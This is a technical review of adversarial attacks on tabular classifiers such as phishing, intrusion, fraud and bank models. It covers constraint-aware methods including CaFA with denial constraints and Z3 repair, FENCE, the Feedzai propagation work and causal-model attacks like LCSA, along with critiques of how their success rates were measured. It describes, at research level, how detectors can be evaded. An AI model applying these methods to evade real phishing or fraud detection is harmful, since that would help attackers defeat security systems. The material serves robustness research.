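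The success rates include records that the classifier got wrong before any attack. These made up 5.3% of the phishing test set, 11.0% of Bank and 13.9% of Adult, too few to explain the high rates.

### How much of the protection was real

The comparison between 87.6% and 60% is inexact. The code for the 2021 attacks wasn't public, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote their own version of the original PGD attack. Their version succeeded on only 32.4% of the phishing records. They also trained a larger network, formed the bins with a different clustering method, and let the solver change up to half of the columns instead of a fifth.

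The original conclusion doesn't hold even with these differences. In the new set-up, under the same kind of rules, the attacks' success rates ranged from 32.4% to 87.6%, so testing only the weakest attack would have made the classifier look fairly robust.

The scoring in 2021 also favoured the classifier, because Sheatsley and colleagues counted every record that DPLL could not repair as correctly classified. This is the usual rule for robust accuracy, but here it means that solver failures make the model appear more robust. On NSL-KDD, longer PGD runs raised the measured accuracy because they left more records that DPLL could not repair.

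On the phishing data, the solver's failure to repair some records may account for nearly all the protection against PGD. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite the original results, in which 60% of PGD's records satisfied the rules after projection and 60% both satisfied the rules and fooled the classifier. If these figures are right, every repaired record fooled the classifier, and the only failures were the 40% that the solver could not repair by changing two columns. CSP's records all satisfied the rules, but the classifier still got 40% of them right, so those failures came from the weakness of the attack itself.

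Constraints can only reduce an attacker's options, so the protection they give depends on how many successful attacks they exclude. On the phishing data, the share of records that withstood the best attack fell from 40% in the original study to 12.4% with CaFA, so most of the apparent protection was due to the limits of the earlier attacks.

But one-value rules can be very loose, as the protocol example shows, so CaFA's result doesn't mean that 87.6% of real phishing pages could evade the detector. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested CaFA on Bank with a different type of learned rule. CaFA's feasible success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as they used larger rule sets that caught more impossible records. Strict rules may therefore offer real protection, although a better attack could again lower the estimate of that protection.

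### The opposite finding a year earlier

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion about network data in an earlier paper with the same lead researcher, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020). They found that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust".

The rules in the 2020 study were simpler and centred on the protocol. They allowed a protocol to appear with a service or flag if at least one training record contained both. The attack, Adaptive JSMA, changed one column at a time and applied the rules as it went. For example, if it switched a UDP flow to the file-transfer service FTP, which runs only over TCP, it also changed the protocol to TCP and set every column that TCP doesn't use to zero.

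Adaptive JSMA succeeded on more than 95% of records from NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, a newer dataset of network attacks. Against one neural network trained on NSL-KDD, it made 99–100% of the attacks of each type look harmless, changing about four of the 123 encoded columns on average. It often set the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised the number of files accessed, because both are associated with harmless traffic in the training data.

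A record altered to describe an IRC chat may no longer describe a working attack. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they could not check this without recreating the original network. Instead, they froze random columns, reasoning that some would be essential to the attack. They tested the 317 records most typical of their classes. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original columns, and was still just under 50% with five.

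The 2020 and 2021 studies differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the rules. The earlier attack could switch the protocol and reset every column that depended on it, while the later one enforced the learned rules with a solver that could change only two columns. The later study also had far fewer columns, used clauses that covered all of them, and limited values to those seen in the record's own class.

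In preliminary experiments for the 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues tried enforcing the learned rules at every step. They found that the feasible records sometimes formed "archipelagos", groups of small islands that a search cannot leave by small steps. For example, (Lyon, France) and (Munich, Germany) are separate islands because changing only the city or only the country produces an invalid pair. An attack stuck on one island may miss adversarial examples on the others.

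*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), the journal version of the 2020 study, appeared two months after the 2021 paper and repeated the conflicting claim that network constraints do not appear to add robustness.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, agreed with the 2021 conclusion. They ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and discarded records whose service or flag did not fit the protocol, or whose categories were invalid. Up to 80.3% of the records were invalid, and for most attacks the measured severity fell by 52.49% to 99.84%. But filtering records after an attack has finished can hide feasible attacks, as *FraudBench* showed for loans. Four of the attacks produced no valid records against a convolutional network. Grini and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex models are more robust, but an attack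 that aimed for valid records might have found some.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (October 2025) instead builds the rules into the search itself, and can also learn them from data. It looks for a single change that works on many records at once, adjusting the weight of each rule during the search. On data that included loans and network traffic, its feasible success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

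## Database constraints and the Z3 solver in CaFA

Ben-Tov and colleagues presented CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attack) at a security conference in 2024. In its standard form, CaFA replaces Valiant's one-value rules with denial constraints, rules that database researchers use to find errors in tables. It learns these constraints from data, alters a record until the classifier misclassifies it, and then uses the Z3 solver to repair the record if it breaks any of them.

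### Rules about pairs of records

A denial constraint is a list of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. If x and x′ are two different loans, one example is:

not ( x.rate = x′.rate and x.term = x′.term and x.amount > x′.amount and x.instalment ≤ x′.instalment )

In other words, if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan must have the larger instalment. Suppose an attack raises a 36-month loan from 10,000 to 10,100 but leaves the instalment at 332.14. If the data contain an ordinary loan of 10,000 with the same rate, term and instalment, the pair meets all four conditions, so the altered loan breaks the rule.

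*Discovering Denial Constraints* (Chu, Ilyas and Papotti) gives a similar example about taxes, in which an American citizen cannot have a lower salary and a higher tax rate than another citizen of the same state. Denial constraints can also link categorical columns. For example, the rule "not (x.city = x′.city and x.country ≠ x′.country)" rejects a record that places Lyon in Germany if the data contain one that places Lyon in France.

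A denial constraint cannot express the instalment formula because its conditions can only compare values, not do arithmetic. Suppose the loans closest to 10,100 on the same terms are 10,000, with an instalment of 332.14, and 10,200, with an instalment of 338.79. The loan rule and its mirror image then allow the 10,100 loan any instalment between those two, although only 335.46 is correct.

### Mining rules from data with errors

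To find such rules, a mining program checks which conditions each ordered pair of records meets. Suppose the data contain three loans with the same rate and term: 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93, 9,600 with 318.86, and 10,000 with 332.14. In every pair, the larger loan has the larger instalment, so the loan rule holds. If a clerk then enters a fourth loan of 12,000 and mistypes its instalment as 39.86 instead of 398.57, the rule no longer holds for every pair.

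| First loan's amount | First loan's instalment | Pairs among three loans | Pairs among four loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger | larger | 3 | 3 |
| smaller | smaller | 3 | 3 |
| larger | smaller | 0 | 3 |
| smaller | larger | 0 | 3 |

Three of the 12 pairs now break the rule, so a program that allowed no exceptions would discard it. It might instead keep a longer version that happens to exclude the error. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a table of 15 taxpayers, in which people with higher incomes nearly always pay more tax than others in their state. The rule holds without exceptions only if it includes an absurd condition, such as that nobody involved is called Julia or lives in Illinois.

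CaFA therefore uses FastADC, a program that accepts rules with a limited share of exceptions. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the limit at 1%. In a table of 1,000 loans, the clerk's error would break the loan rule in at most 999 of the 999,000 ordered pairs, or 0.1%, so FastADC would still accept the rule.

The 1% limit is looser than it sounds because FastADC applies it to pairs of records, although Ben-Tov and colleagues describe it at one point as a share of records. In the taxpayer table, only two of the 210 pairs (0.95%) break the tax rule, but removing the violations would mean deleting two of the 15 people (13.3%).

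Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, because a million records form about a trillion ordered pairs. *Rapidash* (2023) notes that programs of this kind cannot start looking for rules until they have processed every pair. *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents FastADC, which stores the comparisons compactly and ran on average 7.5 and 8.2 times as fast as two earlier programs. But *Discovering Approximate Denial Constraints in Large Databases* (Martin, de Almeida and colleagues) points out that the computation existing programs need still grows with the square of the number of records.

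The number of columns matters even more. A numerical column allows six comparisons (=, ≠, <, ≤, > and ≥) and a categorical one allows two (= and ≠). To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each column only with the same column in the other record. Even so, the 11 columns they used from the Bank data allow about 67 million different rules. The 63 columns in the URL data would allow at least 10³⁰. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* did not use CaFA because FastADC could not handle the number of constraints in its datasets.

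### Cutting the rules to 5,000

A denial constraint involves two records, but an attack changes only one, so CaFA compares the altered record with records from the training data. Bank has about 39,000 training records. Checking 5,000 constraints against all of them would take nearly 200 million comparisons for each altered record. CaFA reduces this number in four steps:

1. It takes a sample of 3,000 training records and the 10,000 shortest constraints.
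2. It scores each constraint on its length, on how many of its conditions pairs of records usually meet, on the share of pairs that break it, and on the share of records involved in a violation.
3. For each constraint, it looks for the training record that makes the best reference, meaning that the other records most often satisfy the constraint when compared with it.
4. It keeps the 5,000 constraints with the highest scores, each with one reference record.

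The process is not fully automatic, because the researchers chose the weights for the scores by inspecting the resulting rankings.

Once the reference record is fixed, a denial constraint becomes a rule about a single record. For example, if the reference is the 10,000 loan, any larger loan at the same rate and term must have an instalment above 332.14.

Step 3 can also produce useless rules. If the reference is the largest loan in the data, every other loan satisfies the rule, so the reference scores perfectly on CaFA's measure. But the rule can never reject a loan within the permitted range.

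### Testing the rules on Bank

On the Bank marketing-call data, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness as the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule. To measure soundness, they took records that satisfied the rules, changed each one to break a relation known to hold in the data, and counted how many changed records the rules rejected.

They used four known relations for Bank. Two of them together require the result of the previous campaign to be "unknown" exactly when there were no earlier contacts with the client. The third requires students to be single and no older than 35, and the fourth requires administrative staff to have a secondary education.

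The table compares the one-value rules from Valiant's algorithm with three sets of denial constraints. F1 combines completeness and soundness into one score, which is high only if both are high.

| Rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
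| Denial constraints, largest set | 3,500,000 | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

Just 100 denial constraints did about as well as 51,000 of Valiant's rules. The chosen set caught three quarters of the deliberately broken records but rejected 11.7% of the genuine ones. The largest set, which combined 7,000 constraints with 500 reference records each, caught every broken record but rejected most of the genuine ones.

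Soundness is also a less strict measure than its name suggests, because only the first two relations exclude impossible records. A 40-year-old can be a student, for example, and 0.2% of the Bank records violate the relation that rules this out. Part of a rule set's soundness score therefore comes from rejecting people who are merely unusual.

### Steps for numbers and categories

CaFA alters records with TabPGD, a version of PGD that treats each type of column differently. TabPGD starts from a random record near the original and runs for up to 100 iterations, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassifies the record.

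The attack can change each numerical value by at most 1/30 of its column's range, in steps of 1/100 of that limit. If loan amounts span 40,000 and instalments span 1,400, the amount can change by up to 1,333 in steps of 13.33, and the instalment by up to 46.67 in steps of 0.47.

TabPGD rounds integer columns to the nearest integer after each step. If the number of open accounts has a range of 60, a step is only 0.02, so a move from 8 to 8.02 would round back to 8. Changes to such columns must therefore come from the random start or from an implementation detail that the published description omits.

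For each categorical feature, TabPGD sums each label's loss gradient over all iterations so far and picks the label with the highest total. The table shows an invented example in which the feature is a loan's purpose.

| Iteration | Gradients (car, medical, wedding) | Totals | Chosen purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | medical |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | wedding |
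| 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | wedding |

The latest gradient alone would have switched the purpose back to medical in the third iteration. Adding up the gradients reduces the effect of a single misleading one. The record also always contains a real purpose. The choice is still a guess, because TabPGD doesn't compare the losses of the three purposes.

Categories don't count towards the limit of a thirtieth, so TabPGD, unlike PGD with a small budget, can switch them freely.

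TabNet, the second type of network in the experiments, represents categories as learned embeddings. TabPGD first moves the embedding as if it were an ordinary set of numbers, then picks the category whose embedding is closest to the result.

### Freezing the least useful columns

TabPGD keeps each change small but may still alter most of the columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore added an extension called CWL0, based on an image attack by Carlini and Wagner. CWL0 runs TabPGD repeatedly and freezes one more column after each run, stopping when the attack fails or after 30 runs.

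CWL0 freezes the column with the lowest value of

gradient × change / range

which estimates how much the change to that column raised the loss, if the gradient is for the rescaled column. Suppose an attack lowers a loan by 800, or 0.02 of its range, and the gradient is −5. The amount then scores 0.10. If the attack also adds two open accounts, or 0.033 of the range, and the gradient is 0.6, that column scores 0.02. CWL0 freezes the number of accounts first. For a category, it adds up the scores of all the one-hot entries.

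### Repairing the record with Z3

The altered record now has valid types and ranges, but it may still break the mined rules. Z3 can check combinations of logical conditions and numerical comparisons, so it works with exact values instead of the bins that Valiant's algorithm requires.

CaFA keeps most columns as the attack left them and uses Z3 to find new values for the rest. Like the method of Sheatsley and colleagues, it first frees the columns that satisfy the fewest conditions in the rules, because changing them is least likely to cause new violations. But it frees as few columns as possible, and never more than half.

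CaFA finds this number by binary search. With ten columns, the answer lies between zero and five. CaFA might first free two columns. If Z3 finds a solution, CaFA tries fewer; otherwise it tries more, so three attempts are always enough. The search works because freeing an extra column never removes a solution. The search can still miss a smaller repair, because CaFA frees columns only in the order of its ranking.

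Z3 returns values that satisfy every rule, or reports that none exist. Suppose an attack raises the amount of a 10,000 loan to 10,400 but leaves the instalment at 332.14, and the reference record is another 10,000 loan on the same terms. If Z3 is allowed to change the instalment, it can return 333, because the rule only requires a value above 332.14. The correct instalment is 345.43, so the repaired loan would still be impossible.

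Z3's repair doesn't involve the classifier either, so it can undo the misclassification. The table shows how the solver affects records that CaFA altered to fool a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

| Share of records, before → after Z3 | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the rules | 49.6% → 93.3% | 16.2% → 66.4% | 20.8% → 61.7% |
| Misclassified | 94.0% → 63.5% | 78.1% → 44.7% | 87.5% → 65.2% |
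| Both | 47.4% → 58.5% | 16.0% → 27.3% | 20.4% → 32.4% |

The repair undid many successful attacks, but it made enough other records feasible to raise the feasible success rate on all three datasets.

About a third of the Bank and Adult records still broke a rule afterwards. Most of the original records satisfied every rule, so restoring the changed columns would usually have made the record feasible again. One likely reason for the failures is that CaFA does not always free the columns that the attack changed.

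### CaFA against older attacks

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with C-PGD, which turns rules into penalties, with MoEvA2, which uses evolutionary search, and with plain PGD followed by Z3. All four had access to the mined rules. The table shows feasible success rates against the MLPs. The last row gives the estimated score for leaving every record unchanged, which is above zero because the networks already misclassified some records and most of those satisfy the rules.

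| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| CaFA without freezing | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| PGD, then Z3 | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| No change (estimate) | 5.1% | 9.7% | 11.8% |

CaFA did best on every dataset, but some of the other attacks scored lower than the unmodified records, including PGD and C-PGD on the phishing data and MoEvA2 on Bank. This can happen when a record is already feasible and misclassified, and the attack makes it infeasible. Beating such an attack is therefore not strong evidence that CaFA comes close to the best possible result.

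The form of the rules may have put C-PGD at a disadvantage. A record satisfies a denial constraint if at least one of the constraint's conditions fails, so each constraint is a long "or" rule, which C-PGD handles badly because it relies on gradients. C-PGD fooled the networks almost every time, but at most 26% of its records satisfied the rules. The PGD baseline used one step size for all columns and didn't keep categories valid, so it left the solver much more to repair than CaFA did.

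The network may also help explain the low scores on Bank. About 88.4% of the clients in the data declined the bank's offer, so always predicting "no" would be almost as accurate as the MLP, which has an accuracy of 89.0%. A network that rarely predicts "yes" is hard to manipulate into predicting it, even if the network has learned little about the clients.

Against TabNet, CaFA's feasible success rate was 44.1% on the phishing data, 17.6% on Bank and 43.7% on Adult. MoEvA2 reached 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7%, and PGD and C-PGD also did worse than CaFA. When the attacks could not use the mined rules, MoEvA2 beat CaFA on phishing and Adult, so CaFA's lead on those two datasets depended on the rules.

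### Columns changed and running time

The next table shows the average number of columns each attack changed in its successful records against the MLPs. The percentages give the average size of the largest numerical change, as a share of the column's range.

| Attack | Phishing (10 columns) | Bank (11 columns) | Adult (13 columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 3.1, 2.0% | 4.1, 1.2% | 3.2, 1.1% |
| CaFA without freezing | 5.5, 0.9% | 6.7, 1.5% | 5.1, 1.5% |
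| MoEvA2 | 2.0, 20% | 2.8, 7% | 6.0, 9% |

Freezing columns cut the number of columns changed by 37–44%, and noticeably lowered the feasible success rate only on the phishing data. MoEvA2 changed fewer columns still on two datasets, but by much larger amounts. Ben-Tov and colleagues state that CaFA changes 15–30% of the columns, but the average numbers of columns changed come to 25–37% of the columns they list.

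Freezing columns helped most when the attack did not account for the rules. Changing fewer values in a record leaves fewer chances to break a rule, and on the phishing data, freezing raised the feasible success rate before any repair from 19.3% to 47.4%.

CaFA took about as long per record as PGD with the solver, and both were faster than C-PGD and MoEvA2. The solver accounted for a large part of CaFA's time, and it had less to do when the attack had changed fewer columns. These times exclude mining the rules, which happens only once per dataset.

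CaFA may still be too slow for adversarial training, which would have to run it on every batch of records. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead look for traces of the solver. They expect repaired records to have more columns with small changes, but they did not test this.

### Marking its own work

CaFA's success rates depend on the same mined rules that the attack tries to satisfy. A record can therefore count as feasible because Z3 found values that the rules should exclude but don't, like the loan of 10,400 with an instalment of 333.

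On Bank, the rules missed about a quarter of the deliberately broken records, so some of the altered records counted as successes for CaFA are probably impossible. The rules also rejected 11.7% of the genuine records in Bank, 15.3% in Adult and 4.6% in the phishing data, so some of the altered records counted as failures may be possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues could have caught more of the impossible records by also checking the altered records against the four known relations, but they report no such test.

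### Eleven real phishing sites

A more independent test is to try to build the object that an altered record describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 recent phishing sites from PhishTank, a public archive, and attacked the records that described them. They then tried to build working pages by hand that matched the altered records and evaded their own phishing classifier.

| Attack | Sites that evaded the classifier |
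|---|---|
| PGD | 0 of 11 |
| PGD with Valiant's rules | 2 of 11 |
| TabPGD | 3 of 11 |
| CaFA without the mined rules | 6 of 11 |
| CaFA | 6 of 11 |

Keeping types and ranges valid made some attacks on real pages possible, and changing fewer columns doubled their number. Adding the mined rules didn't make any more attacks possible on these pages, although the rules had raised CaFA's feasible success rate on the phishing data from 47.4% to 58.5%.

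With only 11 sites, the results are very uncertain. If the sites were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. The test also covers only one classifier with ten input columns.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the mined rules captured some coarse relations, for example that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. The rules did not capture subtler ones, for example that the shares of empty and external links on a page cannot add up to more than 100%. The researchers expect better mining to help.

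Better mining has limited benefit here, because denial constraints cannot add two columns together. Suppose the reference page has 60% empty links and 40% external ones. A constraint can forbid pages that exceed both values, since their total would be above 100%. But it still allows a page with 55% of each, which is impossible because the total is 110%. Enforcing the full 100% limit would take many reference pages, and CaFA keeps only one for each constraint.

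### Kernel machines in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA to compare a neural network with two kernel machines. A kernel machine classifies a record by measuring its similarity to every training record. Kernel ridge regression (KRR) uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a recursive feature machine (RFM) also learns which columns matter most.

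The table shows accuracy before the attack and after CaFA's repair step, when numerical columns could move by up to 3% of their range.

| Dataset | Neural network | KRR | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |
| Adult | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

The results for the phishing data and Bank are mixed, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on both and less robust on Adult. At this budget, only RFM beat the network on phishing and only KRR beat it on Bank. Both kernel machines beat it on both datasets only at the largest budget, 7.5% of the range.

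The accuracies after the attack are also computed only on records that satisfy the mined rules, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. Suppose 40 of 100 altered records satisfy the rules and the model misclassifies ten of them. Its accuracy on those 40 is 75%. If it classified all 100 originals correctly, however, its robust accuracy is 90%, because the 60 infeasible records count as failed attacks. Each model is also scored on a different set of records, which may be why the network's accuracy on Bank rose from 87.8% to 90.3% after the weakest attack, before the repair step.

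KRR's apparent robustness on Bank may also mean little. Always predicting "no" would be right for about 88.4% of clients, so a model with 89.7% accuracy may rarely predict "yes". On Adult, KRR's accuracy before the attack is 72.4%, lower than the roughly 75% a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

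## Carrying a change through to dependent columns

CaFA alters a record first and then uses Z3 to repair it so that it satisfies the rules it broke, which often undoes the misclassification. An attack can instead update the dependent columns as part of every change, so that a larger loan always comes with a larger instalment. To do this, the attacker needs to know which columns depend on which, and how. Some attacks use written formulas for these dependencies, and others learn them from data.

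### Families of columns in FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, presented an attack on classifiers of network traffic that sorts dependent columns into families. A family is a set of columns that must change together, and each family has one leading column. At each iteration, FENCE takes these steps:

1. It computes the gradient for every column the attacker can change and picks the column with the largest one.
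2. If that column belongs to no family, FENCE moves it along its gradient and keeps the record within an ℓ2 budget.
3. If the column belongs to a family, FENCE moves the family's leading column along that column's gradient, then updates the rest of the family by known rules.
4. If the new record is outside the budget, FENCE halves the change to the leading column and updates the family again.

Suppose a computer makes three connections on one port, with 2, 4 and 6 packets. The record holds a total of 12, a minimum of 2, a maximum of 6 and an average of 4. If the attacker adds a connection with 10 packets, the rules change the total to 22, the maximum to 10 and the average to 5.5. The minimum stays at 2, and the record still describes traffic that could exist.

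The leading column's gradient can point the wrong way because it leaves out the effect of the columns that depend on it. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the model's loss on a 36-month loan application. Adding 1,000 euros to the loan amount raises the loss by 0.1 if nothing else changes, and each extra euro of instalment lowers it by 0.01. The gradient for the amount is positive, which suggests increasing the amount. But borrowing 1,000 euros more also adds 33.21 euros to the instalment, so the loss falls by 0.23 overall.

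### Twelve extra connections

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on botnet traffic recorded at a Czech university. Their classifier reads 756 columns, which summarise the traffic on each of 17 ports over one minute. The attacker can only add connections, so the botnet's existing traffic is unchanged. The columns for each port form a family, in which the number of packets in an added connection is set first. The bytes and duration must then be consistent with that number, with at most 1,500 bytes per packet.

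FENCE succeeded on 99% of the records at an ℓ2 distance of 16. In one example, the attacker adds 12 connections, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic. Chernikova and Oprea worked out the log entries this traffic would leave but did not report a test on a live network.

They also measured how well the classifier ranks botnet records above harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 before the attack and 0.93 at a distance of 8. At a distance of 12 it fell to 0.12, which means the classifier rated most of the attacked botnet records as safer than ordinary traffic.

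CAPGD later failed on every record in a dataset with the same 756 columns. Its budget was 0.5, and the two studies may have scaled the columns differently, so the results don't show which attack is stronger. But FENCE has the advantage of adding whole connections, so totals, minimums and maximums change together. Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no tabular attack except their own supported relations between columns, but FENCE already did.

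### Updating during the attack or after it

A second FENCE experiment used a company's records of web domains, some of them malicious. The attacker could change 31 of the 89 columns. The table compares attacks on 412 malicious domains at an ℓ2 distance of 20.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% |
| FENCE with randomly chosen columns | 91.7% |
| FENCE with random columns and random amounts | 57% |
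| C&W, ignoring the rules | about 98%, but infeasible |
| C&W, then recomputing the dependent columns | 2 of 412 domains |

One record produced by the C&W attack described a domain contacted by a single computer, with 233.56 connections in total and an average of 59.94 per computer. With only one computer, the total and the average must be equal. Recomputing the average made them equal, but for nearly every domain this kind of correction undid the attack. FENCE avoids this problem because it computes each gradient on a record that already satisfies the rules.

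A consistent record can still be impractical to produce. In one of FENCE's successful examples, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and suggest freezing the column if changing it is too difficult.

Training the classifier on FENCE's records cut the attack's success rate to 16.5%. The training took 11 passes through the data, each lasting about seven hours.

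### Card payments and running totals

Some columns have a known formula but depend on other records. Melo, Bravo and colleagues studied this problem at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). A fraudster controls the raw fields of a payment, such as the amount, the time and the card. The classifier also uses about 250 engineered columns, such as the card's total spending in the last hour.

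The Feedzai system changes only the raw fields, then carries the effects through to the engineered columns. Some updates are exact. If a card's hourly total is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Moving the payment to another time is harder, because different payments then fall within the hour. Recomputing every total for every attempted attack would take too long, so the system estimates them in one of two ways:

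- For large groups, such as all payments to a big online shop, it looks up the average value of the column at the new time.
- For small groups, such as payments with one card, it uses a regression model. Melo and colleagues trained this model on payments that they had shifted by between a minute and a week, with exactly recomputed totals as the correct answers.

Some columns were hard to predict, so Melo and colleagues removed them from the classifier, with no significant loss of performance. This makes the attack easier to simulate, but it wouldn't suit a lender or bank that needs those columns.

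The budget is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, set with the help of fraud experts. Changing the location uses 4 points, changing the amount uses up to 26, and switching to a different card uses 49. On about 34 million online payments, moderate attacks cut the performance of an ordinary boosted-tree model by about 30%. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss, but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4–7%. Melo and colleagues don't report checking whether the successful attacks still work when the dependent columns are recomputed exactly, so some may depend on errors in the estimates.

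### Predicting a column without its formula

An attacker may know that a column depends on others but not know the formula. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) train a separate regression model for each such column. After every change, each model predicts its column from all the others.

They used this on four columns of an intensive-care dataset. Two belong to a clinical scoring system that relies partly on measurements missing from the table. The other two are a patient's highest and lowest mean blood pressure. The method assumes the dependent columns don't depend on each other, but the highest and lowest pressures do. Two separate models could predict a highest pressure of 80 and a lowest of 82.

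The published procedure can also put fractions back into whole-number columns, because it runs the regressions after rounding.

Itzhakev and colleagues also look for inconsistent records with a separate anomaly detector for each class. If an altered record makes the classifier predict "survived", they compare it with real survivors instead of all patients. On the intensive-care data, one detector flagged 95–97% of the records from an attack that starts with large random changes, but only about 20–30% of those from HopSkipJump. Both attacks used the regressions, and the study has no comparison without them, so it is unclear how much they helped.

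### Learning a causal model from the table

A structural causal model replaces these separate predictions with one connected system. It gives each column x_j an equation:

x_j = f_j(parents of x_j, Z_j)

The parents are the columns that directly determine x_j, and Z_j is random variation that the table doesn't explain. The links between columns must not form a loop, so that the equations can run in order from parents to children. *Where and How to Attack?* (2023) used such models to choose which columns to attack and to work out the effects on other columns. In its example, changing a bank customer's income also changes their debt-to-income ratio.

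In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) learn the whole system from data. Their attack, LCSA (Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack), needs white-box access to the classifier. It first trains ten causal models on different random samples of the data and later averages their predictions.

In each model, every column has its own small neural network. For a numerical column, the network predicts a value, and training reduces the squared error. For a categorical feature, it predicts a probability for each label, and training reduces the cross-entropy. A matrix W records the strength of the link from each column to each other column, and a penalty discourages loops:

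penalty = −ln det(I − W∘W)

Here I is the identity matrix and W∘W contains the squares of the entries in W. With two columns and link strengths a and b in the two directions, the determinant is 1 − a²b². The penalty is zero if either link is zero and 0.065 if both are 0.5, so training tends to remove one of the two links. Each model then keeps only the strongest 10% of its links.

### From parent to child

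LCSA changes the columns in order, parents first. The total change to column j is

δ_j = ν_j + average over the models of [ f_j(altered parents) − f_j(original parents) ]

The attack chooses ν_j, a direct change to the column. The rest of the formula is the change that comes from the parents, which Zhou and colleagues call the ripple.

One test table uses the equations x2 = 2·x1 and x3 = x2 + 0.5·x1, plus a little noise. Suppose the models have learned these equations perfectly, and the attack raises x1 by 0.1 without directly changing the other columns.

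| Column | Original | Change | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2.2 |
| x3 | 2.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 | 2.75 |

The altered record satisfies both equations. If the attack had changed only x1, then x2 would be wrong by 0.2 and x3 by 0.05. Carrying the change through also preserves any noise already in the record, so if x2 had started at 2.01, it would end at 2.21.

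The ripple changes the gradient as well. Raising x1 by one unit raises x2 by 2 and x3 by 2.5, so the slope of the loss for a direct change to x1 is

slope for x1 + 2 · (slope for x2) + 2.5 · (slope for x3)

If the separate slopes are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the combined slope is 1.2. PGD would leave x1 unchanged, but LCSA detects that changing it helps. This avoids the mistake that FENCE can make with its leading column. Slopes can also cancel out, as with 0.5, 0 and −0.2, where the combined slope is zero.

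LCSA applies the perturbation budget after updating the dependent columns, which can break the equations between columns again. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 shrinks the change to x3 from 0.25 to 0.2, so the record has x3 = 2.7 although its other columns require 2.75. An ℓ2 limit, as in C-PGD, can break only non-linear equations.

### How much inconsistency the likelihood limit allows

Nothing in the ripple formula stops the attack from changing x2 directly and leaving x1 as it was. LCSA therefore also limits how unlikely the altered record may be under the causal models. It gives each record a violation score:

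Σ over numbers of (x_j − f_j)² / (2σ_j²) + Σ over categories of −ln(probability of the chosen label)

Here f_j is the predicted value and σ_j is the typical size of the model's error for that column. The altered record's score may exceed the original's by at most γ.

Suppose a model predicts instalments with a typical error of 5 euros, and it predicts one loan's instalment exactly, at 332.14 euros. Changing the instalment to 337.14 euros adds 5² / (2 × 5²) = 0.5 to the score. The altered loan is impossible under the instalment formula, but it counts as only a small deviation under the likelihood limit.

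The main experiments set γ to the median score in the training data. A numerical column contributes about 0.5 to its record's score on average, so in a table with 100 such columns, γ would be about 50. If the instalment column accounted for all of that score, the instalment could be wrong by 50 euros, because 50² / (2 × 5²) = 50. The limit therefore allows a larger error in any one column when the table has more columns.

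LCSA ignores the limit for the first four of its 20 iterations, then subtracts a penalty for exceeding it. C-PGD uses fixed penalties, but LCSA increases the weight of its penalty at each step by half the excess, so a record that stays 2 over the limit adds 1 to the weight each time.

### Blended categories and an unclear budget

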